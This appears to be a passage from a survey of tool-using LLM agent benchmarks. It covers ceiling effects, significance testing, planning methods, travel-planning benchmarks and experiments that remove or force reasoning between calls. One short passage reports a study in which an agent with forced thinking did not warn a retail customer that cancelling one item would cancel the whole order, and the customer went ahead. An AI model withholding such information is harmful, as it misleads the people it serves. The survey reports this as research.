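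AgentFloor also shows that a perfect score can drop with more testing. Gemma 4 26B passed all 45 of the tier A runs matched with GPT-5's. It scored 96% over all 125 of its tier A runs, which included more wordings of the same five tasks.

Comparing two models near the ceiling takes more tasks still. If their true success rates are 97% and 99%, the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is

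n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.97 × 0.03 + 0.99 × 0.01) / 0.02² ≈ 765

This assumes the two models' failures are unrelated. If both attempt the same tasks and the better model never fails one that the other solves, about 390 tasks are enough. With 200 tasks, the expected result is six failures for the weaker model and two for the better one, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time.

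Scores near the ceiling are less noisy than scores in the middle, where separating 49% from 51% would take about 9,800 tasks by the same formula. But the remaining differences near the ceiling are small. Two models at 97% and 99% are only two points apart, though the first fails three times as often as the second.

### Why improvements disappear at the ceiling

A model that already solves 98 of 100 tasks can improve on only two. Even if a new method fixes both and breaks nothing, the result won't be statistically significant.

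If the original version fails fewer than six tasks on a benchmark, no improvement can reach significance at the 5% level under the exact McNemar test, which Kovalenko and Redchych use for their comparisons. The test counts only the tasks on which one version succeeds and the other fails, and checks whether they favour one version more than coin flips would. If all k of these tasks favour the new version, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ, which is 0.5 for two tasks, 0.063 for five and 0.031 for six.

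If a model scores 99% both with and without reasoning between tool calls, the scores can't show whether the reasoning is useless or the tasks didn't need it.

In *SimGuide*, Shah (2026) measured how a score ceiling affected real comparisons. The benchmark has 47 tasks in which a model writes a plan for a user whose preferences may conflict, such as those about work and family. The model runs no tools, and another model scores the plan from 0 to 1. Shah compared a standard user profile with five alternatives: no profile, examples of past decisions, a profile without the rule for resolving conflicts, a flat profile that merges the user's different contexts, and a profile with worked examples.

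One preference, for example, is to avoid flights after 8 p.m. The worked example adds that the user once turned down a 9:30 p.m. flight that was $120 cheaper. Adding such examples helped the weakest model most:

| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score with the standard profile | 0.710 | 0.828 | 0.954 |
| Tasks with a perfect score | 2 of 47 | 8 of 47 | 35 of 47 |
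| Gain from worked examples | 0.094 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Smallest gain detectable with 80% probability | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| Comparisons resolved, out of five | 5 | 3 | 2 |

A comparison counts as resolved when the measured difference exceeds the smallest one the benchmark could reliably detect. For Claude, only the two largest differences met this standard, those from removing the profile and from replacing it with past decisions. Shah estimates that detecting an effect as small as GPT-4o's gain from worked examples would take about 130 tasks.

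The ceiling may not explain the whole pattern. Llama's gain was about 32% of the distance between its score and 1. The same proportion would have given Claude a gain of 0.015, too small for the benchmark to detect reliably. It would have given GPT-4o a detectable gain of 0.056, but the measured gain was half that. The confidence interval for GPT-4o's gain runs from −0.004 to 0.063, so a proportional gain is still possible. Stronger models may also need worked examples less. Shah notes that the examples were generated from the same profiles the models already had, so they may have offered little new information.

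There is also some evidence for the ceiling effect within models. Shah pooled the results for all three models and split them in half by how much room for improvement each task left. Worked examples added 0.061 on the half with more room and 0.022 on the other half. The analysis estimated this room from conditions other than the two it was comparing, because a task that scores badly once by chance will tend to score better the next time, which can look like a benefit.

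### The case for saturated benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues point out that a saturated benchmark can also be a record of success. Filling in a tool's inputs correctly is a real skill that earlier models often lacked. Someone who needs a model to look up order numbers doesn't need a harder test, and may be glad to learn that several cheap models pass.

This argument is sound as long as the claim is limited to tasks similar to those tested. A near-perfect score on single lookups is weak evidence that a model can investigate a late delivery.

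Saturated benchmarks are also useful for regression checks, which test whether an update has broken something that used to work. A model that passes 198 of 200 tasks has little room to improve, but an update could still make it fail any of those 198. If an update causes six new failures and repairs none, the McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.031, so even a three-point drop is detectable. Harder benchmarks can be noisier. When Kovalenko and Redchych compared pairs of runs under conditions that made no measurable difference, between 22 and 147 of 800 conversations switched between pass and fail. A regression check can still miss a decline in reasoning between calls if its tasks don't require that reasoning.

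Once models are equally accurate, it makes sense to compare their costs. Gemma 4 26B and GPT-5 both have an overall pass rate of about 60% in AgentFloor, but Karmakar and Chatterjee put the cost per passed task at $0.0022 for Gemma and $0.0327 for GPT-5. This makes GPT-5 about fifteen times as expensive, assuming Gemma runs on a Mac costing $0.50 an hour. If Gemma runs on a rented GPU at $2.50 an hour, GPT-5 is about three times as expensive.

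Resource use can also reveal differences in tool use that the scores hide, such as the two avoidable fare lookups on the Vienna trip. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which tested 27 models on 191 tasks, limits its matched comparisons of resource use to tasks that both models solved. It also measures the share of calls in successful runs that contributed evidence.

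## Controlled experiments: planning before the calls or between them

Leaderboard scores measure how often models succeed, but not whether reading one result before making the next call helped them. To find that out, researchers have to change how a model works while keeping the tasks the same. They have varied when the model plans, given it the facts in advance, and assigned one part of its work to a weaker model.

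### Writing the whole plan or one call at a time

Otani and colleagues gave four models the same questions under full-horizon and step-by-step planning. With full-horizon planning, the model saw results only if a call failed or came back empty, in which case it wrote new steps from that point.

The prompts were almost identical, except that one asked for "the entire plan" and the other for "one action at a time". Under both methods, the model had the same tool descriptions, the same ten worked examples, a limit of 30 calls and up to eight retries. All the tools only provided information.

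| Question set | Source of the facts | Tools | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | Part of Wikidata | 27 | 929 |
| GrailQA, WebQSP and GraphQ | Freebase | 7 | 1,115 |
| Multi-part HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 2 | 1,000 |

Wikidata and Freebase are knowledge bases, which store facts as links between entities. A typical GrailQA question is which movie under 60 minutes long features Taylor Lautner. HotpotQA questions draw on facts from different Wikipedia articles, and Otani and colleagues combined up to five of these questions into one task.

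Each combination of model, method and question set was run three times, and another language model graded the answers. Each cell below gives the accuracy of full-horizon planning first, then that of step-by-step planning.

| Question set | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 0.804 / 0.806 | 0.901 / 0.912 | 0.834 / 0.848 | 0.908 / 0.870 |
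| GrailQA | 0.725 / 0.726 | 0.804 / 0.782 | 0.722 / 0.740 | 0.845 / 0.691 |
| WebQSP | 0.751 / 0.729 | 0.771 / 0.759 | 0.780 / 0.784 | 0.815 / 0.799 |
| GraphQ | 0.535 / 0.540 | 0.704 / 0.702 | 0.620 / 0.594 | 0.749 / 0.577 |
| HotpotQA | 0.572 / 0.604 | 0.605 / 0.593 | 0.517 / 0.615 | 0.545 / 0.519 |

In 15 of the 20 comparisons, the two methods scored within three points of each other. In the largest exceptions, Gemini scored 15 points lower on GrailQA and 17 points lower on GraphQ when it planned step by step, while Qwen3 scored 10 points higher on HotpotQA.

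Step-by-step planning used between 1.3 and 4.7 times as many input tokens as full-horizon planning, because the model had to process the tool descriptions and examples again before every call. The difference was largest on KQA Pro, which has the most tools. GPT-5-mini used an average of 97,239 input tokens per question there with step-by-step planning and 21,144 with full-horizon planning.

GPT-5-mini wrote about twice as much on KQA Pro when it planned step by step, because it reasoned again before each call. The other three models wrote less when they planned this way. Otani and colleagues report that full-horizon planning also reduced Gemini's output, but their own token counts show an increase.

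### Longer chains and less forgiving tools

Similar averages could hide an advantage for step-by-step planning on complicated questions. To check, Otani and colleagues measured the depth and breadth of each question's correct plan. Depth is the number of calls in the longest chain in which each call depends on the one before. Breadth is the total number of calls divided by the depth. The earlier question about whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees takes four calls, and its longest chain has three, so its depth is 3 and its breadth is 4/3.

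They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a correct answer. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the model is

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁D + β₂B + β₃S + β₄DS + β₅BS + controls

D and B are depth and breadth, measured in standard deviations from their averages. S is 1 for step-by-step planning and 0 for full-horizon planning. The controls cover features such as the type of question. β₄ would be positive if step-by-step planning worked better on long chains, and β₅ would be positive if it worked better on many parallel branches.

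For GPT-4.1-mini on KQA Pro, β₁ was −0.646, so one extra standard deviation of depth multiplied the odds of a correct answer under full-horizon planning by e^(−0.646), or about 0.52. This would lower an 80% chance of success to about 68%. Because β₄ was −0.238, the same increase in depth under step-by-step planning would lower an 80% chance to about 62%.

Greater depth and breadth lowered accuracy under both methods for most models. The analysis produced 24 estimates of β₄ and β₅ across models and question sets. Seven were statistically significant, and six of those favoured full-horizon planning. The exception was Qwen3, which handled broad KQA Pro questions better step by step.

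The methods were not equally good for every model. The estimates of β₃ measure the difference between the methods on questions of average depth and breadth, with the three Freebase sets counted as one. Step-by-step planning was significantly better in three of the 12 comparisons and significantly worse in three others. "Parity" fairly describes the overall pattern, but a developer choosing a method for a particular model could still gain or lose several points.

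Otani and colleagues also made the tools less forgiving in the harder version. The knowledge-base tools required exact field names, whereas they had accepted approximate ones in the main experiment. For HotpotQA, the search tool read only the top-ranked document instead of the top ten.

Accuracy fell by less than five points, or not at all, in 24 of the 40 cases. KQA Pro scores barely changed. Gemini lost the most under step-by-step planning, dropping 17.8 points on GraphQ and 19.0 on HotpotQA, compared with 7.8 and 6.5 under full-horizon planning. GPT-5-mini showed the opposite pattern on HotpotQA, losing 6.7 points with full-horizon planning and gaining 1.4 with step-by-step planning, which put step-by-step planning about seven points ahead. Reading every result may therefore help some models when searches are unreliable.

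### Models that repeat a failed call

Some of Gemini's trouble came from repeating calls that had failed. Otani and colleagues counted the questions on which a model repeated at least one call with identical inputs. On GrailQA, Gemini did this on 29.3% of questions with step-by-step planning and 1.9% with full-horizon planning. On HotpotQA, the shares were 45.5% and 5.9%, and they rose to 66.9% and 13.9% when the search tool read only one document.

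One question was whether John Schlesinger or Barbara Albert was a writer and film producer as well as a director. The search tool found a document about Richard Schlesinger and returned an error. When planning step by step, Gemini reworded the query twice and then repeated it exactly. With full-horizon planning, it had to write out all the remaining steps after each error. It moved on to Barbara Albert and later returned to Schlesinger with a more specific query.

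Otani and colleagues suspect that writing a complete plan encourages a model to change its strategy instead of retrying the last step. The tool may also have contributed. In the published record of the step-by-step attempt, every error message contains Gemini's first query, even after Gemini changed the wording. If Gemini saw those messages, it had little sign that its new queries had reached the tool.

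Repeated calls don't always lead to wrong answers. GPT-5-mini repeated calls on 39.5% of HotpotQA tasks when planning step by step and on 6.3% with full-horizon planning, but its accuracy was only 1.2 points lower with step-by-step planning.

*GroupTravelBench* (2026), which tests travel planning for several people, reports more damage from repeated calls, which ended between 13% and 27% of runs for Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max. Models that reasoned explicitly almost always delivered a plan in that benchmark, but in Otani and colleagues' experiment the two reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini, had the highest repetition rates.

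These loops complicate the comparison between planning methods. A model that reads an error and ignores it can reason between calls but doesn't do it well. If developers fixed that fault, step-by-step planning might outperform planning before the calls on some of these questions.

### What equal accuracy implies

If a model does about as well when it reads results only after a failure as when it reads every result, reasoning between successful calls helps little on these questions. This fits the theory, since most of the questions involve data dependence, which a plan written in advance can handle.

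Several choices made the questions especially suitable for advance planning:

- Otani and colleagues removed HotpotQA questions in which an intermediate step could return several candidates, such as all the players in a team. A model might have had to check those one by one.
- The ten worked examples came from questions similar to the one the model had to answer, so they could show it what a suitable plan looked like.
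- The HotpotQA search tool was itself a language model. It read the documents and returned a short answer, so some of the reasoning about search results took place inside the tool.

Accuracy ranged from 51.7% to 91.2%, which leaves plenty of room for better models, so the result does not show that the benchmarks are saturated. A model can fail even when the residual problem is easy, and the last step is often a simple comparison or count. It may be unable to work out the right calls from the question, and longer or broader plans give it more chances to make a mistake.

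The experiment doesn't show that models can ignore feedback either, because full-horizon planning had access to earlier results whenever a call failed. Otani and colleagues argue that advance planning did badly in some previous studies because those studies gave it no way to recover. They compare constant feedback with feedback after failures, but a plan that runs without an error can still return the wrong fact.

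It is also unclear how far the findings apply to models using the tool-calling interfaces that developers normally provide. Those interfaces don't accept a complete plan with placeholders, so Otani and colleagues had the models write their calls in a custom format. They also limited step-by-step planning to one call at a time, whereas current interfaces let a model send several independent calls in one turn. Sending calls together would reduce the number of times the model has to process its instructions, and so narrow the difference in cost.

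Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined questions and stable tools. They expect step-by-step planning to remain useful when a model has to explore, for example to learn how an unfamiliar database is organised.

### TravelPlanner with and without the search

Another kind of experiment removes the tool calls and tests planning alone, as TravelPlanner's sole-planning mode does. In the benchmark's full mode, called two-stage, the model has up to 30 steps to collect facts and write an itinerary.

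When Xie and colleagues ran both modes in 2024, GPT-4-Turbo produced a fully valid itinerary for 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests in the two-stage mode and 4.4% in the sole-planning mode. The other models produced no valid itineraries in the two-stage mode.

GPT-4-Turbo was poor at collecting facts. For seven-day trips, its notes contained an average of 0.8 flight searches, while the human-made reference plans used 4.0. But perfect searching would not have helped much, because the model failed more than 95% of the time even when it was given the facts.

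In the sole-planning mode, GPT-4-Turbo's itineraries met 80.6% of the individual common-sense constraints, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice, but only 15.2% of the itineraries met all of them. This is roughly what one would expect if the eight constraints were independent, since 0.806⁸ is about 17.8%. The itineraries also had to meet the traveller's own requirements, and only 23.1% met all of those.

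The pass rates for the easiest requests show which problems the facts solved:

| Constraint | Two-stage mode | Sole-planning mode |
|---|---|---|
| No important information missing | 53.4% | 94.5% |
| No invented flights, hotels or other details | 37.4% | 76.4% |
| Sensible route between cities | 44.5% | 99.4% |
| Within budget | 10.1% | 37.4% |
| Hotel's minimum stay respected | 46.8% | 37.4% |
| All constraints met | 1.1% | 8.0% |

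When given the facts, the model left out very little and chose sensible routes. It still went over budget on most trips and often broke minimum-stay rules. Meeting either constraint requires considering the trip as a whole.

The difference between the modes does not isolate how much searching hurts performance, because sole planning also gives the model the cities to visit, taken from a human-made plan. In the two-stage mode, longer requests name only a state, and the model has to choose cities with workable connections. That choice can involve decision dependence, so sole planning removes some reasoning between calls as well as the calls.

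### Where TravelPlanner scores stand now

The 2024 scores are out of date, but researchers still use both modes, for example in *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026). Results now depend heavily on the system around the model. *ATLAS* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, using ReAct with the EvoAgent method, met every constraint on 12.2% of one set of TravelPlanner tasks and 15.6% of another. The model delivered a complete plan every time, so the failures were in the content of the plans.

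Systems that divide up the planning do much better. In *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) split a trip into transport, accommodation, dining and attractions. A language model proposes options for each part under that part's constraints. The system then checks whether the options fit together, for instance within the total budget. If they don't, it records the failed combination and asks for new options.

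Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists this system at 98.3% on the easy requests (*Planning on TravelPlanner Easy*) and 93.3% on the medium requests (*Planning on TravelPlanner Medium*). It lists ReAct at 1.7% on both. The percentages are consistent with 60 requests at each level, so 98.3% would mean 59 successes.

An older system called llm-rwplanning is also close to the top, with 85% on the easy requests and 90% on the medium ones. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, a language model processes the request, search functions collect the travel data, and a constraint solver, which is an ordinary program, works out the itinerary. This is almost pure retrieve-then-plan. Its scores suggest that most of these requests need little reasoning between calls, provided something else can solve the planning problem that remains after the data is collected. The language model still has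 to extract the traveller's constraints correctly, and users may have to revise their request if the solver finds no solution.

Without a specialised system, the newer GPT-5-Chat does far better than GPT-4-Turbo did but remains well short of these scores. It reaches 38.7% with a direct prompt and 39.1% with ReAct in Wizwand's list *Planning on TravelPlanner (Pass@1)*. The best result in that list is 59.3%, from a system introduced in *Mem²Evolve* (2026). Scores from different lists are not comparable. EvoAgent, for example, reaches 49.2% in this list but only 6.7% on the easy requests in the other.

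Newer travel benchmarks have made the residual problem harder again. On *TREK*, the best model, GPT-5.6, produced a fully feasible plan for 46.2% of 533 solvable requests, and the median model did so for 6.6%. GPT-5.6 avoided invented facts on 94.9% of tasks and correctly refused 97.0% of impossible requests. Its main weakness was in meeting all the traveller's stated and implied needs, which it did on 50.7% of tasks.

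### Natural Plan: the same facts, much better planning

A benchmark can also omit tools from the start. *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) puts information collected from Google Flights, Google Maps and Google Calendar directly into the prompt. It has 1,600 trip-planning tasks, 1,000 tasks about meeting friends around a city and 1,000 about finding a free slot in people's calendars. The model makes no calls, so it cannot reason between them, and all the difficulty lies in the residual problem.

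In one trip-planning task, a traveller has 14 days to spend 7 in Reykjavik, 4 in London and 5 in Bucharest, and wants to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. Direct flights connect only Reykjavik with London and London with Bucharest. The solution is:

1. Reykjavik on days 1 to 7.
2. London on days 7 to 10.
3. Bucharest on days 10 to 14.

In 2024, the best model on trip planning, Gemini 1.5 Pro, solved 34.8% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 31.1% and GPT-4o solved 3.7%. On trips with ten cities, every model scored below 5%. The best scores on the meeting and calendar tasks were 47.0% and 48.9%.

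Much of that difficulty has since disappeared. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, report these scores for newer models working without any additional planning software:

| Task | Best score in 2024 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 34.8% | 98.4% | 5.3% |
| Meeting friends | 47.0% | 84.4% | 85.3% |
| Calendar scheduling | 48.9% | 93.0% | 82.9% |

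La Malfa and colleagues consider the benchmark saturated, although GPT-5.4 scored only 5.3%. They found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, in their trip-planning answers, counted a travel day only towards the departure city. The stays in the example add up to 16 days in a 14-day trip because each of the two travel days counts towards both cities, so counting those days only once makes such a trip impossible to fit into the time available. GPT-5.4's low score may well have the same cause.

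This may also explain part of the low scores in 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on trip planning rose from 2.7% with one worked example to 39.9% with 800. The examples may have taught it how the benchmark counts days as well as how to plan.

The newer scores are not precise to the decimal places reported. They come from three runs of 50 problems per task, and another language model, GPT-5-mini, graded each plan against the reference answer. When La Malfa and colleagues had it grade the same GPT-5.4 meeting plans three times, the score varied by 12 points. Some calendar problems also have several valid answers but only one in the answer key, so a model that always gave a valid answer might not score 100%.

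TravelPlanner and Natural Plan, like DeepPlanning, were hard largely because of their residual problems, but that difficulty may not last. Natural Plan went from unsolved to nearly solved because models got better at working with facts they already had, and those gains are not evidence about their ability to choose the next call. Benchmark designers who rely on a hard residual problem to keep scores down can expect scores to rise in the same way.

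### Replacing one part of the tool-use loop

Otani and colleagues changed when a model plans. Cao and Liu (2026), in *PSE*, kept the step-by-step loop and changed which model was responsible for each part of it. They divided every turn into three decisions:

- Planning: whether to search for more tools, use one already found, or finish.
- Selection: which of the available tools to use.
- Execution: what inputs to give the tool.

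All three decisions can draw on earlier results, so they cover most of what reasoning between calls involves. Cao and Liu tested them on 600 tasks from AutomationBench, which simulates business software for sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. Some of the tools change the software's state, and a task counts as solved only if the software ends up in the right state.

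In the control condition, Claude Opus 5.5 made all three decisions and solved 33% of the tasks on the first attempt. Cao and Liu then gave one decision at a time to a weaker model, either Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Claude Haiku 5.5, and left the other two to Opus. Each run started from the same state but then proceeded independently, so the final score includes the later effects of early mistakes.

| Weaker model | Makes the planning decision | Makes the selection decision | Makes the execution decision |
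|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Using Haiku for planning lowered the success rate the most, from 0.33 to 0.19. The four-point difference between using Haiku for planning and using it for execution is only about 1.7 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent. But using Haiku for planning did the most harm in all six business areas, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

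These results show that the quality of decisions between calls affects success on AutomationBench. Cao and Liu did not test a version in which Opus wrote the whole plan in advance, so the results don't establish whether a model must make those decisions one at a time.

A second experiment suggests that much of the difficulty lay in not knowing how the work is normally done. Cao and Liu gave single models a written guide to the workflows in each business area, together with a fixed list of tools, so that they no longer had to search for them. The success rate at the first attempt, known as Pass@1, rose sharply:

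| Model | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.33 in the results table, 0.29 in the text | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.14 in the results table, 0.05 in the text | 0.38 |

The paper's text and table give different starting scores for Opus and Haiku. The table's figures are probably safer to use because they match the averages of its scores for the six business areas. According to the text, both models also improved in every area, but in the table Haiku falls from 0.09 to 0.04 in human resources. Both sets of figures show large overall gains, and in both, Haiku with instructions did better than Opus without them.

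The gains can't all be attributed to knowledge of the workflows, because the models also received the right tools. Cao and Liu built each tool list from the specifications of the 100 test tasks in that area. They state that no test answers leaked, but the list still removed many irrelevant tools and the need to search. The experiment has no condition that supplies the tools without the guide.

Written instructions can also let a model follow a set procedure, such as how a company handles refunds, instead of working out the next step from each result. By the table's figures, the instructions cut Opus's lead over Sonnet from seven points to two, but its lead over Haiku only fell from 19 points to 17. Haiku still had trouble carrying out the procedure when it had the instructions.

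## Experiments that remove or limit reasoning between calls

Cao and Liu changed which model made each decision. Other researchers keep the same model but remove some of its reasoning. If a benchmark requires reasoning between calls, removing that reasoning should lower the model's score.

These experiments alter a model's written reasoning, the text it produces for itself before it makes a call or gives an answer. Some researchers delete the reasoning from earlier steps, some train a model to act after only a brief analysis, some cap the length of the reasoning, and others force a model to write more.

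Deleting earlier reasoning is a milder change than it sounds, because the model can redo the reasoning from information still in the conversation. Suppose a model on the Vienna trip looks up the three hotel prices and notes that Naples is too expensive, so it needs only the other four fares. If researchers delete the note, the model can reread the prices and reach the same conclusion before its next call.

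### Deleting reasoning from earlier turns

Services that pass a conversation from one company's model to another's often remove the earlier reasoning. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects performance on the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks. A turn in these tasks begins with a user message and can include many tool calls.

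The study treats each past turn as a pair (c, s), where c is the model's reasoning and s is everything else: its calls, their results and its reply. Deletion changes (c, s) to (blank, s). There were three conditions:

- Retention keeps the reasoning from every turn.
- Cross-turn deletion removes it from every turn before the current one.
- Mid-session deletion removes it from the first 40% of turns, rounded down, and keeps the rest.

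The study ran eight models three times in each of three conditions, for a total of 72 "experimental cells". Five models attempted all 794 tasks, and the other three attempted a set of 200. The leaderboard's own checker graded the results without information about which condition produced them.

| Model | Reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning deleted | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
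| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% | −51.3 (−55.3 to −47.2) |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% | −16.5 (−20.1 to −13.1) |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 1.3) |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% | 0.1 (−4.1 to 4.3) |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% | 0.2 (−2.6 to 3.0) |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% | 0.5 (−2.2 to 3.2) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% | 3.1 (0.4 to 5.8) |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% | 3.9 (2.9 to 5.1) |

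No model scored near the ceiling, so a ceiling effect can't explain why five of the eight scores moved by about three points or less. Model size doesn't explain the differences either, since the three models with 32 billion parameters range from a loss of 51.3 points to a gain of 0.2.

In a further test on 200 tasks, Li, Jia and colleagues deleted 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of Qwen3-32B's earlier reasoning. Its score stayed between 53.0% and 56.5%, with no steady decline.

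These results are better evidence about the models than about the benchmark. Qwen3-32B had the second-highest score with its earlier reasoning intact and did just as well with it removed, so a model can reach that level without it. Lost facts alone can't explain Baichuan's collapse, because its earlier calls and their results were still there. In one task that it had solved with four calls, it changed directory and stopped when its earlier reasoning was removed. Li, Jia and colleagues suggest that the earlier reasoning keeps such a model on track. A model trained on conversations that include its earlier reasoning may also perform badly without it, whatever the task.

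The deletion also left most reasoning between calls in place. In every condition, the model kept whatever it had written since the user's latest message, so it could look up a fact, reason about it and use that reasoning in the next call. The experiment tests whether the model needs to keep its reasoning from one user request to the next. Many of the tools change the environment, so the results don't apply directly to benchmarks whose tools only return information.

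### A conflicting result on the same benchmark

In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) did find that keeping earlier reasoning helped on the Berkeley multi-turn tasks, by about 2–5% for reasoning models and about 3–5% for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The upper end of the deletion study's interval for Qwen3-8B is a benefit of 2.2 points.

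Small differences in set-up could account for the disagreement. Liu and colleagues averaged three runs and found that changing the random seed alone can shift a multi-turn score by up to about 3%. Presenting the history as separate messages instead of one block of text raised scores by 6–8%, and adding a few instructions to the system prompt also raised them substantially. An effect of 2–5% is hard to measure when differences like these change scores by as much or more.

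The chat template, a script that turns a conversation into the model's input text, might also be responsible. Li, Jia and colleagues formatted each request with the model's official template. If a template drops earlier reasoning by default, the model receives the same text whether the researchers keep that reasoning or delete it. None of the study's three validity checks covers this possibility.

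### Removing the reasoning before every step

The AI company MiniMax tested a more thorough deletion on its M2 model. The company's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), describes removing all earlier reasoning before each new step. A step is one round of reasoning, action and result, so the deletion includes reasoning between individual calls. The model could still reason before each call, but without its earlier plans and conclusions.

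The report describes the results only in words. MiniMax (2025) had already published scores for keeping and discarding earlier reasoning:

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning discarded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

BrowseComp is the most relevant of these to information-only tools, because it asks a model to find facts on the web. Removing M2's earlier reasoning cut its BrowseComp score by more than a quarter. This is evidence that reasoning between calls can improve benchmark scores even when the tools only retrieve information. M2's top score was 44, so the benchmark was also far from saturated for this model.

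The size of the effect is less certain. MiniMax trained M2 on examples that alternate reasoning with tool use, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar situation, as with Baichuan. The company published the scores to persuade developers to pass the reasoning back to the model, and gave no margins of error. Its technical report lists software engineering among the areas with especially large gains, but SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering, has the smallest gain in the table.

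### Training without extended reasoning, and limiting its length

*DeepTool* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter, which runs the code a model writes. One version of each model wrote extended reasoning before every piece of code, and another wrote only a short analysis. The table shows accuracy first without the extended reasoning, then with it.

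| Base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0 / 38.3 | 14.2 / 25.8 | 65.6 / 70.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1 / 36.2 | 13.3 / 35.0 | 69.4 / 82.7 |

The gains are large, especially on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. But these problems state all their facts at the start, and much of the reasoning is about the mathematics. A model that reasons carefully before its first call and then ignores the results might also improve considerably, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning between calls from the effect of better work on the residual problem.

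A second comparison comes closer, because it lets the model reason at every step and changes only whether it can see its earlier reasoning. Keeping that reasoning visible improved results on all seven benchmarks. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 30.0%. The competition has 30 problems and the model attempted each eight times, so the gain is about ten more correct answers in 240 attempts.

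He and colleagues also varied how much the model could write at each step. Accuracy rose with the limit and then levelled off, sooner on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. With a very low limit, the model could do worse than the version trained without extended reasoning, because its reasoning was shallow or broke off partway. A low score under a tight limit can therefore reflect the harm from cutting reasoning short. Testing several limits makes this easier to spot than comparing only full reasoning with almost none.

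### When forced reasoning lowers the score

Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, tested whether more reasoning between calls helps. They gave five models a "think" tool, which only adds a private note to the model's context, and made them use it before every step. The tests covered the retail and airline parts of τ-bench and a set of phone tasks from another benchmark, ToolSandbox.

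Each cell shows the score without the tool, then the score with forced thinking. Scores are pass^2, the chance that a model succeeds on both of two independent attempts at a task.

| Model | Retail | Airline | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.33 / 45.51 | 30.00 / 19.33 | 30.21 / 31.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.48 / 52.46 | 31.33 / 40.67 | 37.65 / 35.57 |
| GPT-5 | 64.78 / 56.23 | 42.67 / 32.00 | 15.77 / 19.64 |
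| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59.71 / 46.09 | 34.67 / 35.33 | 30.80 / 29.91 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.59 / 55.65 | 31.33 / 27.33 | 27.68 / 25.15 |

Forced thinking lowered 10 of the 15 scores. GPT-4.1's score on retail tasks fell from 63.48% to 52.46%, and its single-attempt success rate fell from 73.33% to 65.51%. But its score on airline tasks rose by more than nine points.

Li, Oh and colleagues trace much of the harm to models not telling customers what they needed to know. In one retail task, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. Without the think tool, GPT-4o warned that it could only cancel the whole order, and the customer decided not to cancel. With forced thinking, it wrote a note about the request but didn't warn the customer, who agreed to the cancellation.

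To test this explanation, the researchers added the missing information to failed conversations just before the customer's decision. The models then made the right change to the database more often. Adding text that lacked this information, or adding the model's private reasoning, helped less.

Forced reasoning can also stop a model from making calls. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) told models to consider before acting whether they needed a tool. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B. The models described the intended call but never made a valid one.

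In both experiments, the instruction to think also changed something else that affected the score, such as the messages to the customer or the format of the calls, so neither result shows that the tasks can be solved without reasoning. Researchers who add or remove reasoning need to check for such side effects whether the score rises or falls.

### Four explanations for an unchanged score

If a model's score stays the same when researchers remove its reasoning between calls, there are four possible explanations. The most obvious is that the tasks don't need that reasoning, which would fit Otani and colleagues' finding that models did about as well when they planned their calls in advance.

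**Scores near 100% may hide the loss.** A model that solves 99% of tasks would lose only half a percentage point even if removing its reasoning made failures 50% more common. Very low scores cause a similar problem. R1-Distill-14B solved only 0.9% of the Berkeley tasks with its reasoning intact, so its score could barely fall. None of the deletion experiments described here used a retrieve-then-plan benchmark with scores close to 100%, so the effect of deletion on such a benchmark is still untested.

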